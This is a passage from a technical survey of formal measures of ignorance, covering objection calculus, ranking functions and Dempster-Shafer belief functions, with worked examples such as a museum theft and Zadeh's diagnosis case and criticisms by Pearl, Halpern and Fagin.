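Under this definition, how ignorant an agent is depends on which conditions its language includes. Suppose that someone knows nothing about yesterday's horse race but trusts the newspaper completely. If the language includes "The newspaper names horse 4 as the winner", this person objects to "Horse 4 won" if the newspaper does not name horse 4, and to "Horse 4 did not win" if it does. One of these objections always applies, so the person is minimally ignorant about the race even before opening the newspaper. If the language does not mention the newspaper, the same person, with the same evidence about the horses, has no objection to either sentence and is maximally ignorant.

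The definition therefore measures how much would remain open if the agent knew which conditions held. This differs from a lack of evidence, which is what separates someone new to a coin from someone who has seen it tossed a million times. The amount left open is still worth knowing if someone could check the conditions.

Circuits are a good example. An inverter is a component whose output is on exactly when its input is off. Darwiche describes circuits under three different assumptions about how faulty inverters behave. Applying the definition to an inverter whose input the agent has observed gives the following results:

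| Behaviour of a faulty inverter | Ignorance about the output if the input is on | Ignorance about the output if the input is off |
|---|---|---|
| It may give either output | the inverter is faulty | the inverter is faulty |
| Its output copies its input | none | none |
| Its output copies its input or is stuck at off | the inverter is faulty | none |

In the last row, a faulty inverter either copies its input or is stuck off. If the input is on, a working inverter's output is off, and a faulty one's may be on or off. The agent therefore objects to "The output is on" if the inverter works, doesn't object to "The output is off" in either case, and is ignorant if the inverter is faulty. If the input is off, a working inverter's output is on and a faulty one's is off, so the agent is not ignorant. In all three rows, the agent may have no idea whether the inverter works. Its ignorance differs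 between rows only because of how much it knows about faulty inverters.

### A general theory of support

Objection calculus is one case of the theory that Darwiche and Ginsberg set out in 1992. In this theory, degrees of support can be numbers, sentences or anything else that an agent can combine in a suitable way. The central operation, written ⊕, gives the support for "A or B" when A and B cannot both be true:

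Φ(A ∨ B) = Φ(A) ⊕ Φ(B)

The order and grouping of the terms must not matter. There must be a lowest degree, **0**, which contradictions have and which changes nothing when an agent adds it to another degree. There must also be a highest degree, **1**, which tautologies have and which every degree can reach by the addition of some other degree. Four calculi that meet these requirements are:

| Calculus | Degrees of support | a ⊕ b | Lowest degree, **0** | Highest degree, **1** |
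|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible/impossible | 0 and 1 | the larger of a and b | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | numbers from 0 to 1 | a + b | 0 | 1 |
| Ranking functions | 0, 1, 2, ..., ∞ | the smaller of a and b | ∞ | 0 |
| Objection calculus | sentences | a ∧ b | a tautology | a contradiction |

The scale runs backwards in the last two rows, because ranks and objections measure what counts against a sentence.

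Darwiche's thesis distinguishes an agent's support for A, which is Φ(A), from its belief in A, which is the pair ⟨Φ(A), Φ(¬A)⟩. The agent accepts A if this pair is ⟨**1**, **0**⟩ and rejects A if it is ⟨**0**, **1**⟩. It is totally ignorant about A if the pair is ⟨**1**, **1**⟩, meaning that A and ¬A both have full support.

Since A and ¬A exclude each other and one of them must be true, every belief state satisfies

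Φ(A) ⊕ Φ(¬A) = **1**

The support for A fixes the support for ¬A only if this equation has a single solution. In probability theory, if A has probability 0.3, ¬A must have probability 0.7 for the total to be 1. On the possible/impossible scale, if A has degree 1, ¬A can have degree 0 or 1, because the larger of the two degrees is 1 either way. In objection calculus, if the objection to A is "not normal", the objection to ¬A can be any sentence that contradicts "not normal". In the bird example, the objection to "fly" stayed "not normal" while the objection to "not fly" changed from "false" to "normal".

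Total ignorance is possible only if **1** ⊕ **1** = **1**. That holds when ⊕ takes the larger of two degrees, the smaller of two ranks or the conjunction of two objections. It fails for probabilities, because 1 + 1 = 2. The support for A determines the support for ¬A in only two of the six calculi in Darwiche and Ginsberg, probability and improbability (which replaces each probability p with 1 − p). Darwiche notes that requiring this of every calculus, as Cox does, would exclude possibility and objection calculi from the general theory.

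### Possibility and ranking functions

On the possible/impossible scale, an agent can accept a sentence, reject it, or consider both it and its negation possible. Darwiche proves that belief states on this scale can represent any consistent database in classical logic, which may entail a sentence, entail its negation, or entail neither. An agent is ignorant about a sentence whenever it accepts neither the sentence nor its negation, and ignorance on this scale has no degrees.

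Objection calculus can distinguish the two because it in effect applies this scale separately to each combination of conditions. Before the agent sees that the animal is a bird, "fly" and "not fly" are both possible if things are normal, but only "not fly" is possible if they are not. After the observation, only "fly" is possible in the normal case and only "not fly" in the other.

Ranking functions, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in the 1980s, instead add degrees to the possible/impossible scale. As Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, explain, Spohn wanted a theory that sorts propositions into believed, disbelieved and uncommitted, and revises this sorting when new information arrives. Probability theory only grades them. A ranking function κ gives each proposition a rank, which measures how surprising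 it would be. Rank 0 means not surprising at all. The basic rules are

κ(true) = 0

κ(A ∨ B) = min(κ(A), κ(B))

κ(A | B) = κ(A ∧ B) − κ(B)

where κ(A | B) is the rank of A after the agent learns B. An agent believes A to degree s if κ(¬A) = s and s is greater than 0.

For example, suppose that an agent assigns these ranks to what it might find out about a bird:

| | Flies | Does not fly |
|---|---|---|
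| Not a penguin | 0 | 2 |
| Penguin | 3 | 1 |

The rank of "does not fly" is the smaller of 2 and 1, so the agent believes to degree 1 that the bird flies. It then learns that the bird is a penguin, which had rank 1. The rank of "flies" becomes 3 − 1 = 2 and that of "does not fly" becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent now believes to degree 2 that the bird does not fly. An agent that had accepted "flies" outright, by giving "does not fly" rank ∞, could not have changed its mind in this way.

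At least one of A and ¬A must have rank 0, because κ(A ∨ ¬A) = 0. If both do, the agent is uncommitted. Darwiche and Goldszmidt treat this as ignorance, and they see it as an advantage of ranking functions that an expert can express it by declaring both an event and its negation possible. But there is only one such state, so in ranking functions ignorance, unlike belief, does not come in degrees.

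Darwiche and Goldszmidt translated a network of probabilities for diagnosing car faults into ranks. They chose a small number ε and gave each probability p the rank k for which εᵏ⁺¹ < p ≤ εᵏ. A sentence and its negation therefore both get rank 0 whenever both their probabilities exceed ε, even if one is much more probable than the other. They then compared how the probabilities and the ranks ordered six possible faults, given eight different sets of observations. With ε = 0.2, the two orders agreed every time, apart from ties. With ε = 0.02, the two most likely faults changed places in three of the eight cases. Darwiche and Goldszmidt attribute this to information lost in the translation, which gave both "The engine starts" and its negation rank 0 in several parts of the network.

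They describe a fault as a matter of ignorance when it and its negation both have rank 0. With ε = 0.02, this happens for every probability between 0.02 and 0.98. A mechanic who knew from thousands of repairs that exactly half of all cars with certain symptoms had a flat battery would therefore count as ignorant about the battery. As with the well-tested Euro in possibility theory, this definition does not distinguish evenly split evidence from a lack of evidence.

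### Why Dempster's mass assignments do not fit

Belief functions, which are based on weights that Dempster and Shafer's theory calls basic probability assignments, or mass assignments, distinguish these two cases. Darwiche and Ginsberg's general theory excludes belief functions because it assumes that the supports for two mutually exclusive sentences determine the support for their disjunction. Darwiche and Ginsberg acknowledge that critics may find their theory too restrictive for this reason.

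Friedman and Halpern (2013) point out in *Plausibility Measures*, a paper from 1995, that if A and B exclude each other and both have the lowest degree of support, then "A or B" must have the lowest degree too. Ignorance about a coin breaks this rule, because heads and tails each have the lowest support but "heads or tails" does not. Such ignorance also conflicts with Caticha's version of Cox's theorem.

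The calculi in the table avoid this problem because they record whether anything rules a sentence out. An agent that is ignorant about a coin gives full support to "heads", to "tails" and to "heads or tails", which is consistent with taking the larger of two degrees. Plausibility, 1 − t, is on the same kind of scale, so it might seem that belief functions would fit the theory if Φ(A) were the plausibility of A. They still do not. Consider two people with different evidence about a race between three horses:

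- For the first person, half of the evidence indicates that horse 1 won and the other half indicates horse 2.
- For the second person, half of the evidence indicates that the winner was horse 1 or horse 2, without favouring either, and the other half indicates horse 3.

Both people give horse 1 and horse 2 a plausibility of 0.5 each. But the plausibility of "horse 1 or horse 2" is 1 for the first person and 0.5 for the second, so no function of the two separate plausibilities can give the correct value for both people.

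Objections can express the difference. Suppose each person has two witnesses, exactly one of whom is reliable. The first person objects to horse 1 if the second witness is reliable and to horse 2 if the first witness is. These conditions can't both hold, so there is no objection to "horse 1 or horse 2". The second person objects to both horses if the second witness is reliable, and therefore objects to "horse 1 or horse 2" under the same condition. If we replace each condition with its probability of 0.5, we can no longer tell which conditions overlap.

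A calculus that measures support by arguments for a sentence does not fit the theory either, even when the arguments are themselves sentences. In an example from Darwiche, an agent has an argument for "It has not rained or the grass is wet" because it has an argument that rain would make the grass wet, but it has no argument that it has not rained and none that the grass is wet. The argument for "A and B", by contrast, is the conjunction of the argument for A and the argument for B.

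### Later work

Researchers have made little use of Darwiche's definition of ignorance, and most of the later discussion concerns the general theory. Darwiche's paper on arguments, published a year after the one on objections, does not define ignorance, although the definition would carry over directly to arguments.

Friedman and Halpern make two main criticisms of the theory. They point out that Darwiche and Ginsberg were wrong to claim that the grouping of terms never matters when an agent adds degrees of support. It is guaranteed not to matter only when the degrees belong to mutually exclusive sentences, a restriction that Darwiche's thesis already includes. They also object that the theory cannot start from an existing ranking of possibilities. It counts one degree as at least as high as another only if adding something to the second can produce the first. If someone says only that possibility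 a is more plausible than possibility b, there may be nothing to add to b's degree that would produce a's, and the theory then treats the two as incomparable. Neither criticism affects the definition of ignorance, because the grouping of terms never matters in a conjunction and entailment already orders objections.

The theory has found some use in other fields. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) builds its model on Friedman and Halpern's approach and mentions this theory as a similar one. In statistics, *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) applies the theory to the e-value, a measure of how well a hypothesis fits the data. *The e-value and the Full Bayesian Significance Test* (Stern, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) describes the e-value as a "possibilistic abstract belief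 calculus", because the e-value of "H₁ or H₂" is the larger of the e-values of H₁ and H₂. It also describes tests that can accept a hypothesis, reject it or leave it undecided.

The e-value is useful for precise hypotheses, such as "This coin's bias is exactly 0.5". If an agent spreads its probability smoothly over all possible biases, any single value has a probability of 0, however well it fits the data. To calculate a hypothesis's e-value, a statistician finds the best-fitting bias it allows, then adds up the probability of all biases that fit no better. After a million tosses, half of them heads, no bias fits better than 0.5, so the e-value of "exactly 0.5" is 1. The e-value of "not exactly 0.5" is also 1, because it allows biases as close to 0.5 as we like. In the general theory, full support for both sides is total ignorance, but here the statistician has data from a million tosses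 and still cannot tell a perfectly fair coin from one that is almost fair.

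## How do belief functions put a number on ignorance?

In objection calculus, an agent's ignorance is a sentence that describes when a question stays open. Belief functions instead measure ignorance as the probability that the evidence leaves the question open. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, traces the theory to Dempster's 1967 work on statistical inference, which Shafer turned into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. The theory's main innovation was to assign probability to sets of answers as well as to single answers. If the evidence shows that one of two people committed a crime, but not which one, the probability is assigned to the pair until further evidence distinguishes between them.

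### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose someone has stolen a painting from a museum, and the thief must be the guard, the curator or a visitor. These possible answers form a set, Θ = {guard, curator, visitor}, exactly one member of which is true. Shafer calls such a set a frame of discernment. Each proposition about the thief corresponds to a subset of Θ. If A is "An employee stole the painting", then A corresponds to {guard, curator} and not-A corresponds to {visitor}.

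A witness who is reliable with probability 0.6 says that an employee did it. If the witness is reliable, A is true. If the witness is unreliable, the thief may or may not be an employee. The evidence therefore establishes A with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 it establishes only that the thief is one of the three.

A mass function m records these probabilities. For each set of answers B, m(B) is the probability that the evidence places the answer in B without narrowing it down any further. The masses add up to 1, and in Shafer's theory the empty set has mass 0. After the first witness,

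m({guard, curator}) = 0.6

m(Θ) = 0.4

and every other set has mass 0. Two further functions follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every non-empty B that lies inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that overlaps A

Bel(A), the belief in A, is the probability that the evidence implies A. Pl(A), the plausibility of A, is the probability that the evidence is consistent with A. Here Bel(A) is 0.6 and Pl(A) is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. No set with positive mass lies inside {visitor}, so Bel(not-A) is 0. Every non-empty set either overlaps A or lies inside not-A, so Pl(A) always equals 1 − Bel(not-A). Ignorance about A is the gap between plausibility and belief:

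Pl(A) − Bel(A) = 1 − Bel(A) − Bel(not-A) = 1 − 0.6 − 0 = 0.4

This is the shortfall in the triangle of support pairs. It equals the total mass of the sets that contain answers on both sides of the question, so it can differ a great deal from one question to the next:

| Proposition | Bel | Pl | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee did it | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The visitor did it | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
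| The guard did it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The curator did it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The witness did not say which employee it was, so ignorance about the guard is still total.

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, compares the two approaches in a murder case. A witness who is reliable with probability 0.7 says that the killer is male. Someone who began by giving each sex a probability of 0.5 would now give "male" a probability of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. A belief function gives it only 0.7. Smets argues that the extra 0.15 would be relevant only if a random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male. In the museum case, the extra depends on how one lists the suspects. It is 0.2 if "employee" and "visitor" start out equally probable, and about 0.27 if the three people do.

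Shafer's standard illustration of where masses come from is a message in an unknown code. In an example by Kathryn Laskey, which Pichon gives, a spy sends the word BANANA to report whether the enemy will attack at dawn. The word means "I could not find out" in one code, which she uses with probability 1/3, and "there will be no attack" in the other, which she uses with probability 2/3. The recipient therefore has a mass of 2/3 on "no attack" and 1/3 on the whole frame. These masses are ordinary probabilities about which code the spy used. The recipient has no probability for what the enemy will do if the spy could not find out.

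### The vacuous belief function

Before any witness speaks, the investigator knows only that the thief is on the list. All the mass is then on the frame, m(Θ) = 1, and the belief function is called vacuous. Bel is 0 and Pl is 1 for every proposition that the frame leaves open, so ignorance about each of them is 1. If all the mass is instead on single answers, Bel and Pl are equal, the belief function is an ordinary probability function, and ignorance about every proposition is 0.

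Smets offers an argument that total ignorance must take the vacuous form. Three pieces of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry a proposition. You know that exactly one of the propositions is true, but you have not read any of them. By symmetry, your belief in each should be the same number, α. Smets adds that you have no more reason to believe "A or B" than to believe C, so your belief in "A or B" should be α too. Since A and B exclude each other, any set of answers inside one of them is not inside the other, and

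Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B)

so α ≥ 2α. The only solution is α = 0.

A defender of probability will reject the step from C to "A or B", because "A or B" can come true in two ways and C in only one. Like Van Horn's fourth requirement, this objection is good if belief measures how likely a proposition is, but not if it measures how much evidence supports it.

### Ignorance about a whole frame

The gap between Pl and Bel measures ignorance about one question at a time. Researchers have also proposed measures for a whole frame. One of them, nonspecificity, is an average of the logarithm of the size of each set, weighted by mass:

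N(m) = Σ m(B) log₂ |B|

where |B| is the number of answers in B. In the museum, N is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 before any testimony and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.23 after the first witness. It would be 0 for any probability function. If the frame has only two answers, N equals 1 − Bel(A) − Bel(not-A), so it agrees with the earlier measure.

Other measures combine all of an agent's uncertainty into one number, which can again fail to distinguish ignorance from an even probability. Pichon describes a measure that Thierry Denœux published in 2025, which adds a term for imprecision to a term for inconsistency. With two possible answers, the vacuous belief function scores 1 for imprecision and 0 for inconsistency, while an even probability scores 0 and 1. Both total 1, the highest possible, so a coin that nobody has tossed gets the same total as one that has landed heads half a million times in a million tosses.

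### A second witness

Suppose a second witness, reliable with probability 0.7, also says an employee did it. Dempster's rule combines the two testimonies on the assumption that they are independent, meaning that one witness's reliability has no bearing on the other's. If the second witness were only repeating the first, the rule would count one testimony twice.

The rule multiplies each mass from the first witness by each mass from the second, and gives the product to the answers that the two sets share:

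| | Second witness reliable: employee (0.7) | Second witness unreliable: Θ (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| First witness reliable: employee (0.6) | employee, 0.42 | employee, 0.18 |
| First witness unreliable: Θ (0.4) | employee, 0.28 | Θ, 0.12 |

Adding up the three cells for "employee" gives Bel(A) = 0.88. Bel(not-A) is still 0, and ignorance is 0.12, the probability that both witnesses are unreliable.

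If the second witness says instead that the visitor did it, the products are the same but one of them has nowhere to go:

| | Second witness reliable: visitor (0.7) | Second witness unreliable: Θ (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| First witness reliable: employee (0.6) | no possible answer, 0.42 | employee, 0.18 |
| First witness unreliable: Θ (0.4) | visitor, 0.28 | Θ, 0.12 |

The witnesses cannot both be reliable, because the thief cannot be both an employee and the visitor. Dempster's rule therefore discards the 0.42, which measures the degree of conflict, and divides what is left by 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 so that the masses add up to 1 again:

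Bel(A) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

Bel(not-A) = 0.28 / 0.58 ≈ 0.48

ignorance = 0.12 / 0.58 ≈ 0.21

This step is normalisation. In general, the combined mass of a non-empty set D is

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(D) = [Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is D] / (1 − K)

where K is the degree of conflict. The order in which the witnesses speak makes no difference. Combining any belief function with the vacuous one leaves it unchanged, so an investigator can start from the vacuous function and add evidence as it arrives.

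Shafer justifies normalisation with the coded message. If a message decodes to nonsense under a certain code, the sender cannot have used that code, and the recipient should raise the probabilities of the other codes in proportion. Similarly, the contradiction between the witnesses is evidence that at least one of them is unreliable.

Smets leaves the 0.42 on the empty set as a measure of how much the sources disagree. Belief in A is then 0.18, belief in not-A is 0.28, and only 0.12 stays on the frame. The amount of ignorance that remains after combining contradictory testimony therefore depends on how one treats the conflict.

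Dempster's rule also applies when the new evidence is certain. Suppose only the first witness has spoken, and the investigator then learns that the curator was abroad. The mass of 0.6 on {guard, curator} moves to {guard}, and the 0.4 on Θ moves to {guard, visitor}. Belief that the guard did it rises from 0 to 0.6, and ignorance about the guard falls from 1 to 0.4. Smets's transferable belief model is named after this movement of mass.

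### Nested evidence and possibility measures

If the two witnesses agree, the only sets with positive mass are {guard, curator} and Θ, and the first lies inside the second. Evidence is nested when its sets form a chain like this, each inside the next. Suppose the second witness had been more specific and named the guard. Combining the testimonies would give a longer chain:

m({guard}) = 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70

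m({guard, curator}) = 0.18

m(Θ) = 0.12

The plausibility of the guard is then 1, that of the curator is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, and that of the visitor is 0.12. With nested evidence, the plausibility of a disjunction is the larger of the two plausibilities, and the belief in a conjunction is the smaller of the two beliefs:

Pl(A or B) = max(Pl(A), Pl(B))

Bel(A and B) = min(Bel(A), Bel(B))

For example, the plausibility of "the curator or the visitor did it" is 0.30, the same as for the curator alone. A plausibility function of this kind is a possibility measure, the central notion of possibility theory. We can recover the masses from the plausibilities of the single answers alone by taking the differences between successive values: 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, and 0.12 − 0 = 0.12.

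Possibility theory uses only the two axes of the triangle because its sets with positive mass must be nested. If A and not-A both had positive support, one such set would lie inside A and another inside not-A. These sets would have no answers in common, so neither could lie inside the other. Witnesses who contradict each other produce this kind of evidence, so a possibility measure cannot represent the result, where one side has support of 0.31 and the other 0.48.

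Vague words often produce nested sets. Dubois and Prade consider the statement "Mary is young", where the speaker's cut-off age is uncertain. Everyone younger than 25 is also younger than 30, so the possible meanings are nested. They add that the degrees of belief and disbelief in MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing infections, followed the same rule that at least one of the two is always 0.

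### A DNA match on an island

*Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2015) applies the theory to a standard problem in forensic statistics. One of the N + 1 inhabitants of an island has committed a crime and left DNA at the scene. Each inhabitant has the DNA profile found there with probability p, independently of the others. The police pick an inhabitant at random, and this person's profile matches.

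The usual analysis begins by giving every inhabitant the same probability of guilt, 1/(N + 1), and arrives at a probability of 1/(1 + Np) that the suspect is guilty. Kerkvliet and Meester object to charging each islander with some probability of guilt merely for living there. Their starting point gives belief 1 to "an islander did it" and belief 0 to the guilt of each individual. Once the police find the match, the evidence shows that the culprit is among the people with the profile. It proves the suspect's guilt only if nobody else has it, so

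Bel(guilty) = (1 − p)ᴺ

With 101 inhabitants and p = 0.01, belief in the suspect's guilt is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, compared with a probability of 0.5 in the usual analysis. No evidence supports the suspect's innocence, so belief in innocence is 0 and the remaining 0.63 or so is ignorance.

The belief in guilt also depends on how the police found the suspect. If they tested the inhabitants in random order and stopped at the first match, it is the probability that only one islander has the profile, given that at least one does. With the same numbers, that is about 0.58, compared with about 0.63 in the usual analysis. The quality of the tests matters too. If tests are inconclusive in 1 percent of cases and rule the person out in 98 percent, the belief after a random pick drops to 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, because an islander whose test was inconclusive might be the culprit.

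If a random islander committed each of a long series of such crimes, half of the matching suspects would be guilty, so 0.5 would be a better forecast of guilt than 0.37. The belief of 0.37 is the probability that the DNA evidence excludes everyone else. A court may care more about that probability, particularly if it has no grounds for treating the culprit as a random islander.

Belief functions can also start from partial evidence. In another of Kerkvliet and Meester's examples, a witness gives the suspect's innocence a support of 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is uncommitted. Half of the total mass is on the combination "innocent, and no further evidence exists". If further evidence turns up, it rules out that combination, and normalisation doubles the remaining mass to bring the total back to 1. Belief is then 0.4 in innocence and 0.5 in guilt, with 0.1 uncommitted.

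Some critics consider the theory unsuitable for courts because a court has to reach a verdict, while the theory allows zero belief in both guilt and innocence. Kerkvliet and Meester reply that these critics confuse believing with deciding. A court should convict only if belief in guilt is high enough, so a suspect goes free when there is no evidence either way.

### What a belief of zero means

Norton's more basic objection is that Bel(A) = 0 may represent either ignorance about A or disbelief in it. The museum case shows that Bel(A) alone does not distinguish the two. After the first witness testifies, Bel is 0 for both "the guard did it" and "the visitor did it", although the witness has given evidence against the visitor and said nothing about the guard in particular. If the investigator then found that no visitor had been in the building, the visitor's innocence would be certain, but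 Bel for "the visitor did it" would still be 0.

These cases differ in the belief in the negation. The pairs ⟨Bel(A), Bel(not-A)⟩ are ⟨0, 0⟩ for the guard, ⟨0, 0.6⟩ for the visitor after the testimony, and ⟨0, 1⟩ for the visitor once the investigator knows that the building was empty of visitors. A belief function assigns a value to every proposition, so Bel(not-A) is always available. Norton's objection therefore rules out reading an agent's attitude to A from Bel(A) alone, but it doesn't rule out using the whole function to represent ignorance.

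### Zadeh's example

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory. In his example, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. Both give a tumour a mass of 0.1, but the first gives the other 0.9 to meningitis and the second gives it to concussion. The rule multiplies their masses for a tumour, the only diagnosis they share, to get 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. It treats the remaining 0.99 as conflict and normalises by dividing 0.01 by 0.01, so a tumour ends up with a mass of 1 even though both doctors thought it unlikely.

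Pichon defends the result. The first doctor gave concussion no mass, which amounts to calling it impossible, and the second did the same with meningitis. If both doctors are reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. A conflict of 0.99 strongly suggests that at least one of them is unreliable, and in that case the investigator should not use the rule on their opinions as they stand.

Allowing for a little doubt about the doctors changes the result considerably. If each is reliable with probability 0.9, the first doctor's masses become 0.81 for meningitis, 0.09 for a tumour and 0.1 for the whole frame, and the second doctor's change in the same way. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.41 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.13 to a tumour and 0.05 to the frame. The strange conclusion came from treating the doctors as infallible. The original example reveals little about how the theory handles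 ignorance, because neither doctor left any mass uncommitted.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that no principle determines how much conflict is too much. If the limit were 0.70, an investigator would accept a result when the conflict was 0.6999 and reject it when the conflict was 0.7001. The paper also argues that discounting the sources beforehand, as in the calculation above, does not fix Dempster's rule if the conflict remains high. In that calculation, the conflict is still about 0.80 after discounting.

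Others have replaced the rule. Ronald Yager's version moves all the conflicting mass to the whole frame, and a version by Dubois and Prade moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets that produced it. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares them on Zadeh's example:

| Set of diagnoses | Dempster | Yager | Dubois and Prade |
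|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Meningitis or tumour | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Concussion or tumour | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

These rules count disagreement as ignorance. Ignorance about the tumour is 0 under Dempster's rule, 0.18 under Dubois and Prade's and 0.99 under Yager's. For the two witnesses who contradict each other about the museum thief, both alternatives would assign the conflicting mass of 0.42 to the whole frame, making ignorance 0.54 instead of the 0.21 under Dempster's rule. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) again uses an example of Zadeh's type to argue for a new rule.

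### Pearl's criticism

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl raises problems that would remain even with a different rule. He interprets Bel(A) as a probability of provability, the probability that the available evidence proves A. But people usually want to know the probability that A is true. An engineer testing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to rule out every other explanation.

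Pearl illustrates the difference with a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he will toss a fair coin and guess "ham" on heads and "turkey" on tails. Heads and tails each get a mass of 1/2, but Paul has no evidence about which sandwich Mary made. Neither outcome proves that Peter will be right, so Bel(Peter is right) = 0. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, however, his belief rises to 1/2, because heads would now guarantee a correct guess. It also rises to 1/2 if he learns that it is turkey.

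This violates what Pearl calls the sandwich principle, that your degree of belief in a proposition should lie between the degree you would have after learning B and the degree you would have after learning not-B. An agent that acted on its value of Bel could raise its expected winnings just by imagining the answer to a question, and might pay for an answer that could not affect its choice. Pearl stresses that normalisation does not cause the problem, since the example involves no conflict.

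Kerkvliet and Meester discuss an example with the same structure and defend assigning zero belief to a match. They argue that since we know nothing about how the second quantity came about, it might always be the opposite of the first, and then the two would never match. But Mary makes her sandwich before Peter tosses the coin, so her choice cannot depend on how it lands. A probability of 1/2 for a correct guess seems right whatever she chose.

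Adding this information to the belief function removes the ignorance about the sandwich. If "right" and "wrong" each have a belief of 1/2, every set that carries mass must lie inside one or the other. The same is true of "heads" and "tails". Each of these sets must then be a single combination, such as heads and ham, which is the only combination in both "right" and "heads". This makes the belief function an ordinary probability function. A belief function therefore cannot express total ignorance about the sandwich together with the knowledge that a fair coin is independent of it.

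Belief functions also cannot represent some simple bounds on probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and we know only that each has a probability between 0 and 1/2. A belief function with these bounds would give each outcome a belief of 0 and each pair of outcomes a belief of 1/2. Each of the three pairs would then need a mass of 1/2, for a total of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

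Pearl considers conditional knowledge the most serious gap. Someone may know that B holds with certainty 0.9 if A is true and with certainty 0.7 if A is false. Even if they know nothing about A, they should believe B to a degree of at least 0.7. Belief functions commonly encode the first rule as evidence for "not-A or B" and the second as independent evidence for "A or B". B follows only if both rules hold, so Bel(B) = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is below 0.7.

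### Belief as evidence and belief as probability

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, attribute many of the problems with belief functions to confusion between two views of them. On the first view, a belief function is a generalised probability, and Bel(A) is a lower bound on how probable A is. An agent can update such a function when it learns a new fact. On the second, a belief function represents a body of evidence, which changes whatever probabilities an agent already had. It makes sense to combine two bodies of evidence, which is what Dempster's rule is for.

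The distinction explains an example that led Kerkvliet and Meester to reject Dempster's rule. Past tosses show that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a separate study of its shape gives the same figure. If these are treated as two belief functions and combined with the rule, heads gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69, which is higher than either source suggested. Both figures are estimates of the coin's probability of landing heads, so by Halpern and Fagin's argument they should not be combined. Each museum witness, by contrast, gives a separate reason to believe that an employee did it, and two reasons together should be stronger than one.

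Pearl's version of the Three Prisoners puzzle illustrates the opposite mistake, updating a probability as if it were evidence. One of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. The jailer tells prisoner 1 the name of another prisoner who is innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could name either of the others, and we do not know how the jailer would choose. Under Dempster's rule, belief that prisoner 1 is guilty rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives. If we instead update every probability function that fits what we know, the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the jailer chooses. This range violates the sandwich principle, even though each probability function obeys it, because the range widens from exactly 1/3 whichever name the jailer gives.

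The second method can also lead to surprisingly weak conclusions. In an example from Kerkvliet and Meester, evidence with a weight of 0.9 indicates that one of two parents committed a crime, and evidence with a weight of 0.1 indicates that their son did. The investigator then learns that the culprit is male. Dempster's rule transfers the 0.9 to the father. The second method, which updates each probability function, gives the father a lower bound of 0, because all of the 0.9 might have belonged to the mother. Kerkvliet and Meester find 0.9 the more appropriate answer.

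The choice of updating method also changes the measure of ignorance. When the curator turns out to have been abroad, Dempster's rule puts ignorance about the guard at 0.4. Updating each probability function instead leaves the guard's probability of guilt anywhere between 0 and 1, so ignorance is still 1. Dempster's rule assumes that the curator's alibi has no bearing on whether the witness is reliable. But if the curator was much more likely than the guard to be the thief, the alibi also makes it less likely that the witness was right to blame an employee, and the belief that the guard did it should be lower than 0.6.

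## Is ignorance the same as not knowing, not understanding or having contradictory evidence?

In objection calculus and belief function theory, ignorance is a lack of anything that counts for or against a sentence. Most logicians start from knowledge instead, and have built separate logics for agents that do not know whether a sentence is true, do not understand it, or do not realise that they are ignorant of it. Other logics cover agents whose evidence supports both a sentence and its negation. Several of these states can accompany a lack of support, but none of them is the same as lacking support.

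### Not knowing whether

Epistemic logic describes an agent's knowledge by means of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains, an agent knows A if A is true in every world that the agent considers possible. If K stands for "the agent knows that", the agent is ignorant whether A when

¬KA ∧ ¬K¬A

An agent is "ignorant whether" A is true when A is true in at least one world the agent considers possible and false in at least one other. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) traces the logic of this notion to Wiebe van der Hoek and Alessio Lomuscio, who in 2004 treated "ignorant whether" as a basic operator that does not have to be defined in terms of knowledge.

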